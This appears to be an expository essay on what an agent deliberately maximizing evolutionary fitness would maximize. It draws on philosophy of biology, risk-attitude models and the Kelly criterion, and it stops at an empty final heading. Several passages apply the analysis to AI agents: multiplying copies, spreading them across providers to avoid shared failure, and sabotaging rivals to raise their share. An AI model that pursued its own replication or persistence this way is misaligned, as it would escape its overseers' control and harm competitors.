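# What an agent that deliberately maximized its fitness would maximize

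## Natural selection and the idea of an agent that aims at fitness

In evolutionary biology, fitness means success in surviving and reproducing, and biologists commonly say that natural selection favors whatever has more of it. Plants and animals survive and reproduce without any notion of fitness, and people mostly pursue food, comfort, company and status without thinking about it. But the economist Robin Hanson predicted in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that after enough further evolution our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants".

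Hanson meant the prediction to hold for both biological and artificial descendants, in any environment that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish people who break their norms, or a world government decides who may reproduce, descendants will please the mobs or the government as a means to reproduction. He thinks the prediction also holds if whole communities or work teams reproduce as single units. His main reason is that a simple, abstract goal should guide action better across varied environments than a collection of inherited desires. He had raised the question as early as 1997 in *Evolved Preferences*, an email asking whether evolutionary pressure would change what our descendants want. In a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, he partly changed his mind, saying that an agent may know the abstract goal internally while professing other values in public, largely to show which allies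 it stands with.

In the 2021 post, Hanson sets aside three questions as "details". The first is whether all kinds of long-term descendants get the same weight. The second is how the preference varies with time and number, since more descendants, or later ones, might not always be better. The third is whether an agent should mind risks that strike all its descendants together more than risks that strike them separately. Suppose an agent founds ten settlements, each with an even chance of perishing, so that five survive on average. If each settlement faces its own separate danger, all ten perish about once in a thousand cases. If they all depend on the same disaster, all ten perish half the time. An agent that cares only about the average number of survivors is indifferent between the two situations, but one that cares about leaving any descendants at all strongly prefers the separate dangers.

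For Hanson's purpose, these are probably details. He wants to know roughly what sort of creatures will exist in the future, and a creature that wants many descendants fits his description however it settles them. But the creature does have to settle them, because they determine what it does.

### What selection requires

Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, a survey of the philosophical problems around the concept, give the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, heritability and differences in fitness. In a toy population, half the animals have brown fur and half have grey. Each animal has one parent, for simplicity, and inherits that parent's color. Brown animals leave two surviving young on average, and grey animals leave one. Brown animals therefore make up two thirds of the next generation, four fifths of the one after and eight ninths of the third. The trend stops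 if any of the conditions is missing. If every animal is brown, there is no color difference for selection to act on. If the young don't inherit color, the brown animals' gains are lost each generation. If both colors leave equal numbers of young, their shares stay the same, apart from chance.

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Symons (1990) objects to equating selection with mere differences in reproduction. Differences in reproduction count as selection for a trait only if the trait causes them. If lightning happens to kill most of the grey animals, brown fur spreads, but biologists call that drift.

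Selection leaves an animal with habits and appetites that tended to produce young in the past. An animal that acts on these, aiming at its next meal rather than at fitness, is an adaptation executor. The term comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes them as saying that "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An explicit fitness maximizer represents its own fitness as a goal and chooses actions for their effect on it. Human taste buds are an example of adaptation execution. If they tracked fitness, the same page points out, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

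An agent that aims at fitness and a creature shaped by natural selection can behave almost identically in the environment where the selection took place. Hanson allows for this when he says that selected brains act as if they valued descendants, at least in such environments. The two behave differently when something new comes along, such as egg and sperm banks.

In the 2022 LessWrong post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that people regularly give up genetic success for other things they value. Some readers then tried to work out what a maximizer would do. Ben Pace estimated that a woman who gave birth every nine months throughout her fertile years would have about fifty children, while her body produces hundreds of thousands of eggs. A maximizer would have most of her eggs removed and pay or persuade other women to carry them. Pace guessed that many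 women could have 50 to 100 children this way and that a few could have tens of thousands. He pictured a market in which rich women buy pregnancies and poor women spend more than half their lives pregnant, on a planet with ten to a thousand times its present population. For men, a comment on *Some humans are fitness maximizers* proposes meeting or faking every criterion for sperm donation and donating as often as possible under a dozen false identities.

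These are guesses by forum commenters, and one of the commenters, Shoshannah Tekofsky, disputed them. She argued that a woman who tried Pace's scheme would risk public condemnation and legal trouble, and her children might grow up as outcasts, so the plan would have to keep working long after her death. Tekofsky also knows people who make their major life decisions around the number and quality of their offspring. Her objection is a good one against Pace's plan, but it gives less support to the claim that people are maximizers, because a maximizer would have turned the plan down after estimating the loss in descendants, and hardly anyone makes that estimate. Rob Bensinger suggested a sharper test in the same discussion. If poor children with few options tend to have more children of their own, a parent who was maximizing would be strongly tempted to raise poor children, and revulsion at the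 idea would be odd. Tekofsky replied that parents may misjudge the benefit, which would make them bad optimizers but still optimizers. But if we allow enough misjudgment, any behavior would count as optimizing. Symons had made a plainer observation decades earlier, that most people knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more because they have seen couples of ordinary means raise very large families.

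The commenters also disagree, without quite saying so, about what a maximizer would maximize. Pace counts births, while Tekofsky looks at what happens to a family line after the mother dies. Another participant says that anyone planning millennia ahead should maximize the survival of the group, and a fourth says that a count of genes means nothing unless it includes the spread of ideas. They cannot settle what a maximizer would do about egg donation while they have different quantities in mind.

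### Why an agent needs a measure when selection does not

Natural selection works whether or not anyone settles how to measure fitness. LessWrong's entry on adaptation executors describes evolution as "a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce". Brown fur spreads through the toy population whether a biologist counts births, grandchildren or copies of a gene. Ramsey and Pence report that some philosophers hold the statisticalist interpretation, on which fitness is only a convenient summary of events and investigators use their judgment to choose how to measure it in each case. Others hold that fitness is a real cause of reproductive success. The dispute is still open, but on both views brown fur spreads whether or not anyone resolves it. Soares considers whether natural selection would have "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their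 genome, and concludes that the question is nonsense because evolution can't want anything.

Firms face something similar. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels, in which a slow outer test (death, bankruptcy, reproductive fitness) trains and constrains a faster inner process that may be misguided. Bankruptcy removes a firm without anyone having a theory of corporate fitness, but managers have to settle next year's budget before they know which budgets lead to bankruptcy.

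An agent that chooses its actions for their effect on fitness needs a maximand, a quantity that it tries to make as large as possible. The maximand has to rank the available options before the outcome is known, and "Do whatever will turn out to have survived" doesn't rank them. For example, an AI agent might have enough money for either one heavily protected copy of itself or a thousand copies in exposed data centers. The thousand copies would do very well if no attack came, but only the protected copy would survive an attack. The right choice under the instruction therefore depends on whether an attack will come, which the agent doesn't know. To choose, it has to estimate the chance of an attack, which it can do from evidence about the world. It also has to decide how much better a thousand surviving copies are than one, which is a question about its goal that the instruction doesn't settle.

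Biologists have long faced a version of this problem. If an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it actually has, then "the fitter organisms out-reproduce the less fit" is true by definition and explains nothing. Many philosophers responded by defining fitness as the number of offspring an organism is disposed to leave, regardless of luck. An agent that aims at fitness must also define it by prospects rather than results, and for a more pressing reason, since it cannot act on results that have not happened yet.

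Symons, using a colleague's analogy, compares the rule "maximize the number of offspring you rear" to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win". The fitness rule is, if anything, less definite than "win". Checkmate ends a chess game and both players can recognize it, but evolution has no final position, so even "survive" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a date.

The agent also cannot determine what to maximize from the historical record alone. In most past environments, a creature that had more births also had more grandchildren and more copies of its genes in circulation, so the record fits all of these goals about equally well. The goals diverge under new conditions, which is where Hanson argues that an explicit goal should outperform inherited habit.

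### Four choices in any definition

Any definition of fitness that gives an agent something to maximize must specify what to count, over what period, how to account for chance, and with whom the agent compares itself.

Deciding what to count is hard even for plants. Ramsey and Pence ask whether genes, organisms, populations or species can all have fitness, and they note that individuals are easy to tell apart in alligators and apple trees but hard to tell apart in aphids and aspens. Many trunks in an aspen grove can grow from one root system, so an agent in the aspen's position would have to know whether a new trunk is a descendant or more of itself.

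The period matters because early and late counts of offspring can rank the same birds differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a bird that hatches a large brood and divides a fixed amount of food equally among the chicks, so that all of them starve, whereas a smaller brood would have lived. The bird with the large brood has more offspring than a bird with a smaller one on hatching day, but none a few weeks later.

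Suppose that one type of organism always leaves two offspring, while another leaves ten with probability 0.4 and none with probability 0.6. The second type averages four offspring, so it is fitter if fitness is the average number of offspring. But the first type leaves more offspring than the second in six cases out of ten. This makes it fitter under an early definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, which calls one organism fitter than another when it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring.

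Absolute fitness is success measured by number of descendants, while relative fitness is success measured as a share of the population or against the success of rivals. If a type now has share *p* of the population and multiplies by a factor *W*, while the population as a whole multiplies by the average factor *W̄*, then its share in the next generation is *p* × *W* / *W̄*. If two types start with half the population each, and the first doubles while the second triples, the average factor is 2.5, so the first type's share drops from 50 to 40 percent even though its numbers have doubled. Suppose the first type can sabotage its rival, which reduces its own factor to 1.8 and the rival's to 1. It then has fewer descendants than it would have had without the sabotage, but about 64 percent of the population. An agent that maximizes its share would therefore choose sabotage, while one that maximizes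 absolute fitness would not.

Hanson writes mostly of "more descendants", which suggests an absolute number, though he adds "relative to rivals" in a parenthesis. He also warns people who are content with their present values that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior". An agent that maximized its number of descendants would act differently from one that maximized its share whenever it could increase that share by holding others back.

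### Resources, copies, market share and persistence

For firms and AI agents, four everyday quantities are candidates for fitness. Resources are the money, energy and computing power that the agent controls. Copies are the duplicates of the agent that exist or run, such as instances of a model. Market share is the agent's portion of sales or use in some field. Persistence is the chance that the agent still exists at a given date. People easily switch from one to another because a thriving firm tends to have plenty of all four.

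They lead to different choices as soon as a decision requires giving up some of one for more of another. For example, suppose a firm that runs an AI agent has $10 million to commit. The figures are invented, and all describe the firm's prospects five years on.

| Plan | Average funds | Average copies running | Average market share | Chance the firm still exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money in reserve | $11 million | 1,000 | 5% | 99% |
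| Give the model away | $4 million | 1,000,000 | 10% | 80% |
| Undercut every rival's price | $6 million | 50,000 | 40% | 70% |
| Stake it on one risky venture | $30 million | 2,000 | 8% | 50% |

Each of the four plans is best by one measure, so a manager told to maximize the firm's fitness could defend any of them. The measures in the column headings also depend on further choices. Five years is an arbitrary horizon. The $30 million is an average over possible futures, and in half of them the firm no longer exists. Most of the million copies run on other people's machines, and those people can alter the copies or switch them off. The 40 percent depends on which companies the manager counts as rivals.

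## Expected offspring and the treatment of risk

Identical twins live in the same place and are equally healthy. Lightning kills one before it has any young, and the other goes on to have several. The philosopher Michael Scriven described such a pair in 1959, and Sober (2020) recounts in *Fitness and the Twins* how many philosophers of biology have since used the twins to argue about what fitness is. The usual verdict is that the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky, but if fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, the surviving twin was fitter.

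If fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has, then "the fitter organisms out-reproduce the less fit" is true by definition. Ramsey and Pence point out that this definition also removes the difference between selection and drift, because every stroke of luck counts as a difference in fitness. An agent that judged its plans this way would drop a sound plan after one lightning strike and repeat a reckless plan that happened to succeed.

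Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), proposed that fitness is a disposition to leave offspring. This view is called the propensity interpretation. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the dead twin was likewise disposed to have as many young as the survivor. The disposition can be described by the probabilities of leaving no offspring, one, two, and so on. Because it exists before the outcome and can differ from it, the disposition can help explain the outcome.

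To compare two organisms, a biologist has to reduce each list to a single number. Brandon, Mills and Beatty used the expected number of offspring, which multiplies each possible number by its probability and adds up the results. In an example from Sober's *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001), an organism has no offspring with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.25, and two or three with probability 0.125 each. Its expected number is 0.875, which is roughly the average it would reach if it lived its life many times in identical circumstances. The number covers survival as well as fertility. If an egg has probability *p* of becoming an adult, and an adult has *e* offspring on average, the egg's fitness is *p* × *e*, so a trait that makes an animal robust but sterile has a fitness of zero.

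In his paper on the twins, Sober argues that evolutionary theory doesn't require an answer to whether they were equally fit, because it deals with the fitness of traits such as brown fur, not of particular animals. This suits an agent deciding what to do, since it can't control whether lightning will strike but can choose a policy and assess how well that policy does on average over all the occasions when it might apply.

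Some philosophers reject the propensity interpretation. In 2004, Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg proposed an ecological definition, on which one organism is fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the design problems of their environment. Suppose one AI agent is better at resisting attacks and another is better at finding customers. The definition doesn't rank them until someone decides how much each problem matters. The natural way to decide is by how much each affects survival and reproduction, which leads back to counting descendants.

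The statisticalists, who see fitness as only a summary of events, offer an agent even less guidance. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew distinguish a "vernacular" notion of fitness, roughly being well equipped for life, from a "predictive" one, a precise quantity in a model that holds only in particular circumstances. They think no general formula connects the two. A biologist can therefore choose a measure to suit the question at hand, but an agent whose only goal is fitness has no further question to guide the choice.

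### When the average grows and the population dies out

The expected number of offspring ranks an agent's options, so it is a natural first candidate for what the agent would maximize. But it has a weakness when the effects of good and bad luck multiply over time. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one.

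In an example that Sober retells, a population's size is multiplied by 1.1 in a good year, which has probability 0.9, and by 0.3 in a bad year, which has probability 0.1. The mean factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02, so the expected size rises by two percent a year. But a decade with nine good years and one bad year multiplies the population by 1.1⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.71. The tenth root of that, about 0.966, is the geometric mean growth factor, the constant yearly factor that would have the same effect. Because it is below one, the population almost surely dies out in the long run.

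After a century, the expected size is more than seven times the starting size. But a population with the typical ten bad years has shrunk to about three percent of its starting size, and only about one population in five has grown. After a thousand years, the expected size is some 400 million times the starting size, while a typical population that began with a trillion members has died out. Among a huge number of such populations, nearly all would disappear, but a very few would become enormous and pull up the average.

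The two figures differ because the expected size adds up possible futures, while a population lives through its years one after another. A future with no bad years contributes a great deal to the sum even if it is very unlikely. A population that falls to 0.3 of its previous size needs about thirteen good years to recover, and it usually has another bad year before then.

So an agent that maximizes expected descendants would choose this population over one of constant size, even knowing that its descendants would almost certainly die out. Biology doesn't settle whether that choice is a mistake, because the answer depends on what the agent wants.

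### Variance within and between generations

The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out how much variability in offspring number reduces a type's fitness. The reduction depends on whether members of the type share the same good and bad luck.

Sober illustrates this with small populations in which individuals reproduce asexually and then die. In one, two individuals of type A always have two offspring each, while two of type B have either one each or three each, depending on the generation. The next generation contains four A's and either two or six B's, so A's share is either 4/6 or 4/10. A's expected share therefore rises from 50 to 53.3 percent, even though both types average two offspring per individual.

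For this case, where luck varies from one generation to the next, Gillespie's formula for fitness is approximately

mean − σ²/2,

where σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The formula approximates the geometric mean, and it works best when a type roughly replaces itself each generation and its luck varies only a little. It is less reliable when bad years are rare and severe. In the Lewontin and Cohen example it gives about 0.991, while the true geometric mean is 0.966. Sober reports that Beatty and Susan Finsen (the same Susan Mills who had proposed the propensity interpretation) later pointed out that the skew of the distribution, its lopsidedness, can matter as well as the variance.

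Now replace the B's with two individuals of type C, each of which has one offspring or three on its own toss of a coin. Often one does well while the other does badly, and the two C's then have four offspring between them, the same as the A's. The A's expected share is 51.7 percent, so they still gain, but by less. For luck that varies within a generation, Gillespie's approximation is

mean − σ²/*N*,

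where *N* is the number of individuals in the whole population. Gillespie's own example was a bird whose nest has about one chance in ten of escaping predators. If the bird lays ten eggs in one nest, it has a 90 percent chance of leaving no young. If it lays five eggs in each of two nests, the chance falls to 81 percent. It averages one surviving chick either way, but the variance falls from 9 to 4.5. In a population of 100 birds, the formula gives the single nest a fitness of 0.91 and the two nests 0.955. In a population of a million, the difference is negligible.

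Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture, too far apart to affect each other. The number of cows has no influence on how many calves any of them has, yet it appears in the formula for their fitness. He concludes that fitness in this case can't be a propensity of the organism, because it depends partly on population size, which has no effect on the organism.

Defenders of the propensity interpretation have answered in two ways. In 1990 Brandon added a correction term to the expected number of offspring. The term depends on the environment and the variance, and biologists have to specify it for each population. Roberta Millstein, in *Probability in Biology* (2016), argues that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce over a specified number of generations. According to Ramsey and Pence, she thinks the interpretation does not depend on any particular formula and leaves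 the comparison of probability distributions to mathematical biology. Her answer may well save the propensity interpretation as an account of what fitness is, but an agent choosing between two policies has to compare the distributions, so it needs a particular formula.

Sober also identifies the assumption behind Gillespie's corrections that is important for an agent. Variance lowers fitness only if fitness is supposed to predict a type's share of the population. If fitness only has to predict how many individuals of the type there will be, the ordinary mean is enough. Two C's have four expected offspring, as do two A's. Their expected shares differ because a type's share is its number divided by the total, and its own offspring add to that total. If the C's had three offspring each, their share would rise from a half to only 60 percent, while if they had one each, it would fall to a third.

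### Independent and shared risk

Economists call a risk idiosyncratic if it strikes individuals independently, like the separate dangers in the example of the ten settlements, and aggregate if it strikes them all together, like the common disaster. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives predators as an example of idiosyncratic risk and a very harsh winter as an example of aggregate risk.

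In *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996), the economist Arthur Robson built this difference into a general model of which attitudes to risk natural selection favors. He found that selection favors the type with the most expected offspring in an unchanging environment, but in a randomly changing environment it favors a type that dislikes shared risks more than independent ones.

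Suppose each copy of an agent can choose between a safe policy, which leaves 1.4 successors on average with very little variation, and a gamble, which leaves three successors or none with equal chance. The gamble has the higher mean, 1.5. The table shows results for a thousand starting copies over ten generations. In the middle column, each copy makes its own draw, and in the right-hand column, one draw per generation decides the result for every copy.

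| | Safe policy | Gamble, independent draws | Gamble, one shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number per starting copy | 28.9 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Typical total | about 28,900 | about 57,700 | 0 |
| Chance that all have died out | practically none | practically none | 1,023 in 1,024 |

With independent draws, about half the copies succeed in each generation, so the population grows by a factor close to 1.5 and ends up about twice as large as the safe population. With a shared draw, the population survives only if all ten draws succeed. This happens in one case in 1,024 and produces 59,049 copies for every copy at the start, which accounts for the whole mean of 57.7.

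Independent draws protect an agent only if it already has many copies. The line descended from a single gambling copy has about a 62 percent chance of eventually dying out, because its first few draws may all go badly. If the agent starts with ten copies, the chance that every line dies out is below one percent. An agent with only one copy therefore has to take some care even with independent risks if it wants to survive.

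Most real risks are partly shared. Okasha gives the rule that Robson and the biologist John McNamara derived for such cases. For each possible state of the environment *s*, find the average number of offspring *r*(*s*) across the individuals of a type, then take the logarithm of that average and weight it by the probability of the state:

Σ *p*(*s*) log *r*(*s*).

Selection in a large population favors the type with the highest total. If all the risk is independent, *r* is the same in every state and the rule reduces to maximizing expected offspring. If all the risk is shared, it reduces to maximizing the geometric mean.

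For example, suppose that in nine years out of ten, on average, the copies' gambles are independent and yield a mean of 1.5 successors, but in the other year a problem strikes all the copies at once and the mean falls to 0.6. The gamble's overall mean is 1.41, slightly better than the safe option's 1.4. But its geometric mean is only 1.37, so after a century with typical luck the safe copies outnumber the gamblers nearly ten to one. A shared risk can therefore reverse the choice even when the gamble still has the higher overall mean.

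Robson's rule can even favor a gamble that looks worse to every individual. Suppose one gamble gives each individual one or nine offspring with equal chance, and everyone who takes it gets the same result. Another gives one or eight with equal chance, and each individual's result is independent. The first offers each individual more, but a large population that takes it grows in the long run by a factor of three per generation, the geometric mean of one and nine, while one that takes the second grows by a factor of about 4.5. Economists normally regard it as irrational to choose a gamble that offers less at the same odds, but selection also depends on whether others of the same type get the same result.

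In his 1997 email, Hanson suggested that Robson's paper might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague. The explanation fits the model, though people might also fear a plague more because it would remove the neighbors and doctors who help after a heart attack.

Later models make the result less general. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), let births and deaths happen continuously instead of once per generation. They found that sudden disasters that cut the population still call for extra caution about shared risk, as in the discrete model, but shared variation in birth and death rates does not. Robson and Larry Samuelson, in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (2019), found conditions under which shared risk to fertility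 at young ages raises a population's growth rate, while such risk at old ages lowers it. An agent that always followed the simple rule would therefore sometimes make sacrifices for safety that did not help its descendants.

### Letting some copies gamble

When one random draw decides the outcome for everyone who gambles, the best policy for long-run growth is often to have some individuals gamble while the rest play safe. Heller and Nehama (2023) give an example in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*. The safe option leaves one offspring, and the risky one leaves an average of either four or a quarter, with equal probability. If everyone plays safe, the population stays the same size. If everyone gambles, the geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, so the population doesn't grow in the long run either. If half the population gambles in each generation, the population is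 multiplied by either 2.5 or 0.625, and the geometric mean is 1.25, which is long-run growth of 25 percent per generation.

They also prove that it is best for some to gamble and others not to when the mean of the gamble is higher than the safe amount but its harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to low outcomes, is lower. Nobody should gamble if the mean is no higher than the safe amount, and everybody should if the harmonic mean is at least as high as the safe amount.

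In the choice between three-or-none and a safe 1.4, the gamble's harmonic mean is zero, because one outcome leaves nothing, but its arithmetic mean is higher than 1.4. Growth is therefore highest when some but not all copies gamble. If a fraction *a* gambles on a shared draw, the population grows by a factor of 1.4 + 1.6*a* after a win and 1.4 − 1.4*a* after a loss. The geometric mean of these factors is highest when *a* is one sixteenth. This raises long-run growth only from 1.4 to about 1.403, but an agent that maximizes it would still have one copy in sixteen gamble. It would also have to choose the gamblers afresh from the whole population in each generation, because if the gamblers' successors always gambled, the first loss would end their line.

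If each copy cared about its own expected share of the next generation, the copies would settle on the same fraction. When hardly any copies gamble, a winner triples while everyone else grows by 1.4, so its share multiplies by about 2.14. Because it wins half the time, its expected share rises by about seven percent. As more copies gamble, a win enlarges the whole population more, so each winner's share grows less. The advantage disappears when one sixteenth of the copies gamble. Heller and Nehama credit McNamara with the general result that individuals who maximize their relative success produce the best mixture. They doubt that this happened for most of our evolutionary past, since each individual would have had to know what the whole population was doing. A company that runs thousands of copies of a program can look up what all of them are doing.

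But a single gambling line that tried to maximize its expected share would still almost surely die out if it kept gambling. While the line is rare, its expected share rises, as its expected number does, because a few very good outcomes outweigh the many in which it has disappeared. So an agent that counts shares instead of numbers will arrive at geometric mean growth only if it also cares about what will almost surely happen in the long run.

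### Why copies of the same software may share risks

Animals of the same species differ in their genes, live in different places and make different mistakes, but copies of an AI model can have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. An input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too, and an attacker who has found a way into one copy can try it on all of them. The copies may also depend on one cloud provider and one company's bank account, and a single court order may cover them all. The risk to a thousand copies can therefore be more like the harsh winter, which affects all the animals at once, than the predator, which kills them one at a time.

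The copies are also likely to take the same gambles when they see the same evidence. This doesn't in itself mean that they share the same outcome. If a thousand copies each bid for a different contract, they have in effect made one decision, but the results of their bids are largely independent. If they all invest in the same company, their returns all depend on how that company performs.

An agent that wanted its copies' risks to be independent could place them with different providers and give them different work. It could also have each copy draw a random number and gamble with a probability of one sixteenth, so that about 62 copies in a thousand would gamble even though all followed the same rule. Flaws in the weights are harder to deal with, because the remedy is to make the copies differ, and the agent then has to decide how different a successor can be and still count as its offspring.

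### The Kelly rule and Samuelson's objection

Investors have argued for decades about the same choice, because financial returns multiply as offspring do. In 1956 John Kelly showed that a gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth at each bet gets the highest growth rate in the long run. Taking logarithms turns the product of many returns into a sum, and the average of a long series of independent terms almost surely settles near its expected value. The Kelly rule therefore maximizes geometric mean growth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, lists among the rule's merits that it reaches large, distant targets in the least time and maximizes the median outcome, which half of all outcomes exceed. He lists as a fault that it can require extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks very favorable.

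The teaching site Fight Finance reproduces a gamble from a paper by Paul Samuelson, the rule's best-known critic. Each dollar staked returns $2.70 or $0.30 with equal chance. The mean return is $1.50, but the geometric mean is √(2.70 × 0.30) = 0.90. Two investors each start with a dollar and play a hundred rounds. One stakes everything each time. The other follows the Kelly rule, which here means staking about 42 percent of current wealth and keeping the rest in cash. If half the rounds are wins, the Kelly investor ends up with almost $14,000 and the other with less than a hundredth of a cent. The investor who stakes everything beats the Kelly investor only with at least 66 wins, which happens in about one in 1,100 sets of a hundred rounds.

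Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, disputed the inference that the Kelly rule must therefore give, at least approximately, the highest expected value of whatever the investor wants from final wealth. The investor who stakes everything has an expected final wealth of 1.5¹⁰⁰ dollars, about 400 quadrillion, while the Kelly investor's is about 190 million. Someone who wants the largest expected amount of money should therefore stake everything, and more rounds widen the gap. A cautious person might reasonably stake less than the Kelly rule recommends. If the value of having *W* dollars is −1/*W*, so that losses matter far more when wealth is near zero, the best stake is about 20 percent, whether ten rounds remain or ten thousand.

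In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), an essay in words of one syllable, Samuelson granted that the Kelly investor will, "with odds that go to one", beat a person who bets according to "my own tastes for risk". He denied that this gave him a reason to change his tastes. In Ross's (1999) similar account, some people had concluded that any choice other than the Kelly rule was irrational because the rule eventually wins, and Samuelson replied that this fact was too weak to support their conclusion.

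The Kelly rule's advantage can also take a long time to appear. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, found that the long run "can be quite long" for risky ventures, though the rule comes close to dominating within a moderate number of plays when risk is low. In Samuelson's gamble, the investor who stakes everything is still ahead of the Kelly investor about one time in six after ten rounds. Whether real markets drive out investors who ignore the rule also depends on prices and on how much investors spend.

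Kelly's argument shows that if agents pass their policies on to their successors and keep facing the same kinds of independent draws, those whose policy has the higher geometric mean growth will almost surely outnumber the others by an ever larger factor. An agent that wants its descendants to predominate in the far future, with a probability as close to one as possible, should therefore maximize geometric mean growth. Samuelson's argument shows that this is one of several goals that an agent seeking fitness could have. An agent that wants the greatest expected number of descendants makes no error when it takes the shared gamble, even though its line will almost surely die out. It has no reason to change its goal just because few agents with that goal will survive.

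An agent told only to maximize its fitness would have grounds for maximizing either geometric growth or its expected number of offspring. Geometric growth is the right choice if fitness is defined as what selection favors and "favors" means "almost surely makes predominant after many generations", which is close to how biologists use the word when they discuss changing environments. But the expected number of offspring is also a standard measure of fitness, and it correctly predicts the average result over many separate populations.

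Sober compares the Lewontin and Cohen example to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, with the prize doubling for each further toss. The expected payment is infinite, yet few people would give more than about $10 to play. An agent that maximized expected descendants would give up a guaranteed trillion descendants to play the same game with descendants as the prize. However, no real environment has room for unlimited descendants. Suppose there is only room for a thousand copies per starting copy. The safe policy, which multiplies the copies by 1.4 each generation, fills that room in twenty-one generations. An agent that looks at least that far ahead can't improve on the safe policy by gambling, even if it only cares about the expected number. Limited room therefore makes the two goals agree more often,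 though they can still disagree when the limit is high or the agent looks only a short time ahead.

Geometric mean growth also has a serious defect as a quantity to maximize. If each year brings any chance that a shared disaster will leave an agent with no copies, the geometric mean is zero, because one factor of zero makes the whole product zero. A policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of total loss each year then gets the same score as a policy with an even chance. Since no policy is completely safe, an agent that applied the rule strictly to an endless future would score every option zero and have no reason to prefer any of them. It would have to compare policies by how long its descendants are likely to last, or by how many there will be by a particular date.

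## How far ahead fitness looks

An agent that counts its descendants on a particular date has to choose the date. The expected number of offspring covers only one generation, and the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 work on sex ratios showed that this can be too short. Sober illustrates Fisher's point with two mothers, one with five sons and five daughters and the other with ten daughters. They are equally fit if fitness is the number of children, but they can differ greatly in their number of grandchildren.

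Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many young as the females. If the next generation consists of 100 males and 300 females, who have 600 young, each male has six on average and each female has two. The mother of five sons and five daughters can then expect 5 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 40 grandchildren, while the mother of ten daughters can expect only 20. If males were more common, daughters would be the better choice. The advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common, which is why selection tends to keep their numbers about equal, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

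Counting grandchildren isn't always enough either. Sober sees no limit in principle on how many generations a measure of fitness may have to cover, since what an organism does can affect the prospects of its distant descendants. Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, describe a "grandchildless" mutation in some fruit flies, which leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes them all sterile. Other species have mutations that cause sterility only after dozens of generations. Giving less weight to less fertile offspring doesn't remove later generations from the calculation. Biologists do calculate such weights, called reproductive values, but an offspring's weight depends on how many young it will have and on the weights of those young.

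Counting by generations can also hide a difference in how fast organisms reproduce. Suppose one organism has two young and then dies at age five, another does the same at age ten, and their descendants follow the same patterns. Both have two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. After thirty years, though, the first has 64 living descendants and the second has eight. Pence and Ramsey therefore measure fitness over time instead of generations.

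### Short-term and long-term fitness

Sober discusses a puzzle that John Beatty and Susan Finsen raised in 1989. Trait A produces more offspring than trait B up to a certain date, then fewer, and eventually none. A seems fitter in the short term and B in the long term, so which is fitter?

Sober answers that there is often no need to choose between short-term and long-term fitness. Long-term fitness summarizes a series of short-term values, and the two can differ without contradiction. He compares the traits to two babies, the first more likely to reach age 20 and the second more likely to reach age 60. For example, the first might have a 99 percent chance of reaching 20 and, if it does, an 80 percent chance of reaching 60, so its overall chance of reaching 60 is 79 percent. If the second baby's chances are 97 and 90 percent, its overall chance is 87 percent.

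A biologist can report both figures, but an agent may have to commit to one policy. Suppose policy A triples the agent's descendants in each of the first five periods and halves them in every later period, while policy B multiplies them by 1.5 throughout. After eight periods, A has produced about 30 descendants for each one at the start and B about 26. After nine, A has about 15 and B about 38. An agent should therefore choose A if it plans for eight periods and B if it plans for nine. The horizon matters here only if the first choice binds the agent's successors. If the policy can be changed later, following A for five periods and then B is best for every horizon.

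Robert Brandon objected to long-term definitions of fitness because selection works one generation at a time and has no foresight. Sober replied that a long-term probability implies no more foresight than a short-term one. Pence and Ramsey make the same point with uranium. Physicists can define its half-life by its expected behavior over thousands of years, even though no atom's decay depends on the future. They also cite Marshall Abrams, who argued that long-term probabilities follow mathematically from short-term ones. A long-term measure therefore makes sense, but an agent maximizing it would still need to know how far ahead to look.

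In 1953 the biologist J. M. Thoday defined fitness as the probability of surviving for a given long period, such as 100 million years. Pence and Ramsey object that any such cutoff is arbitrary, because nothing justifies counting what happens just before it and ignoring what happens just after. They also reject W. S. Cooper's measure, the expected time to extinction, because biologists can't derive the usual measures of fitness from it.

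### An infinite horizon

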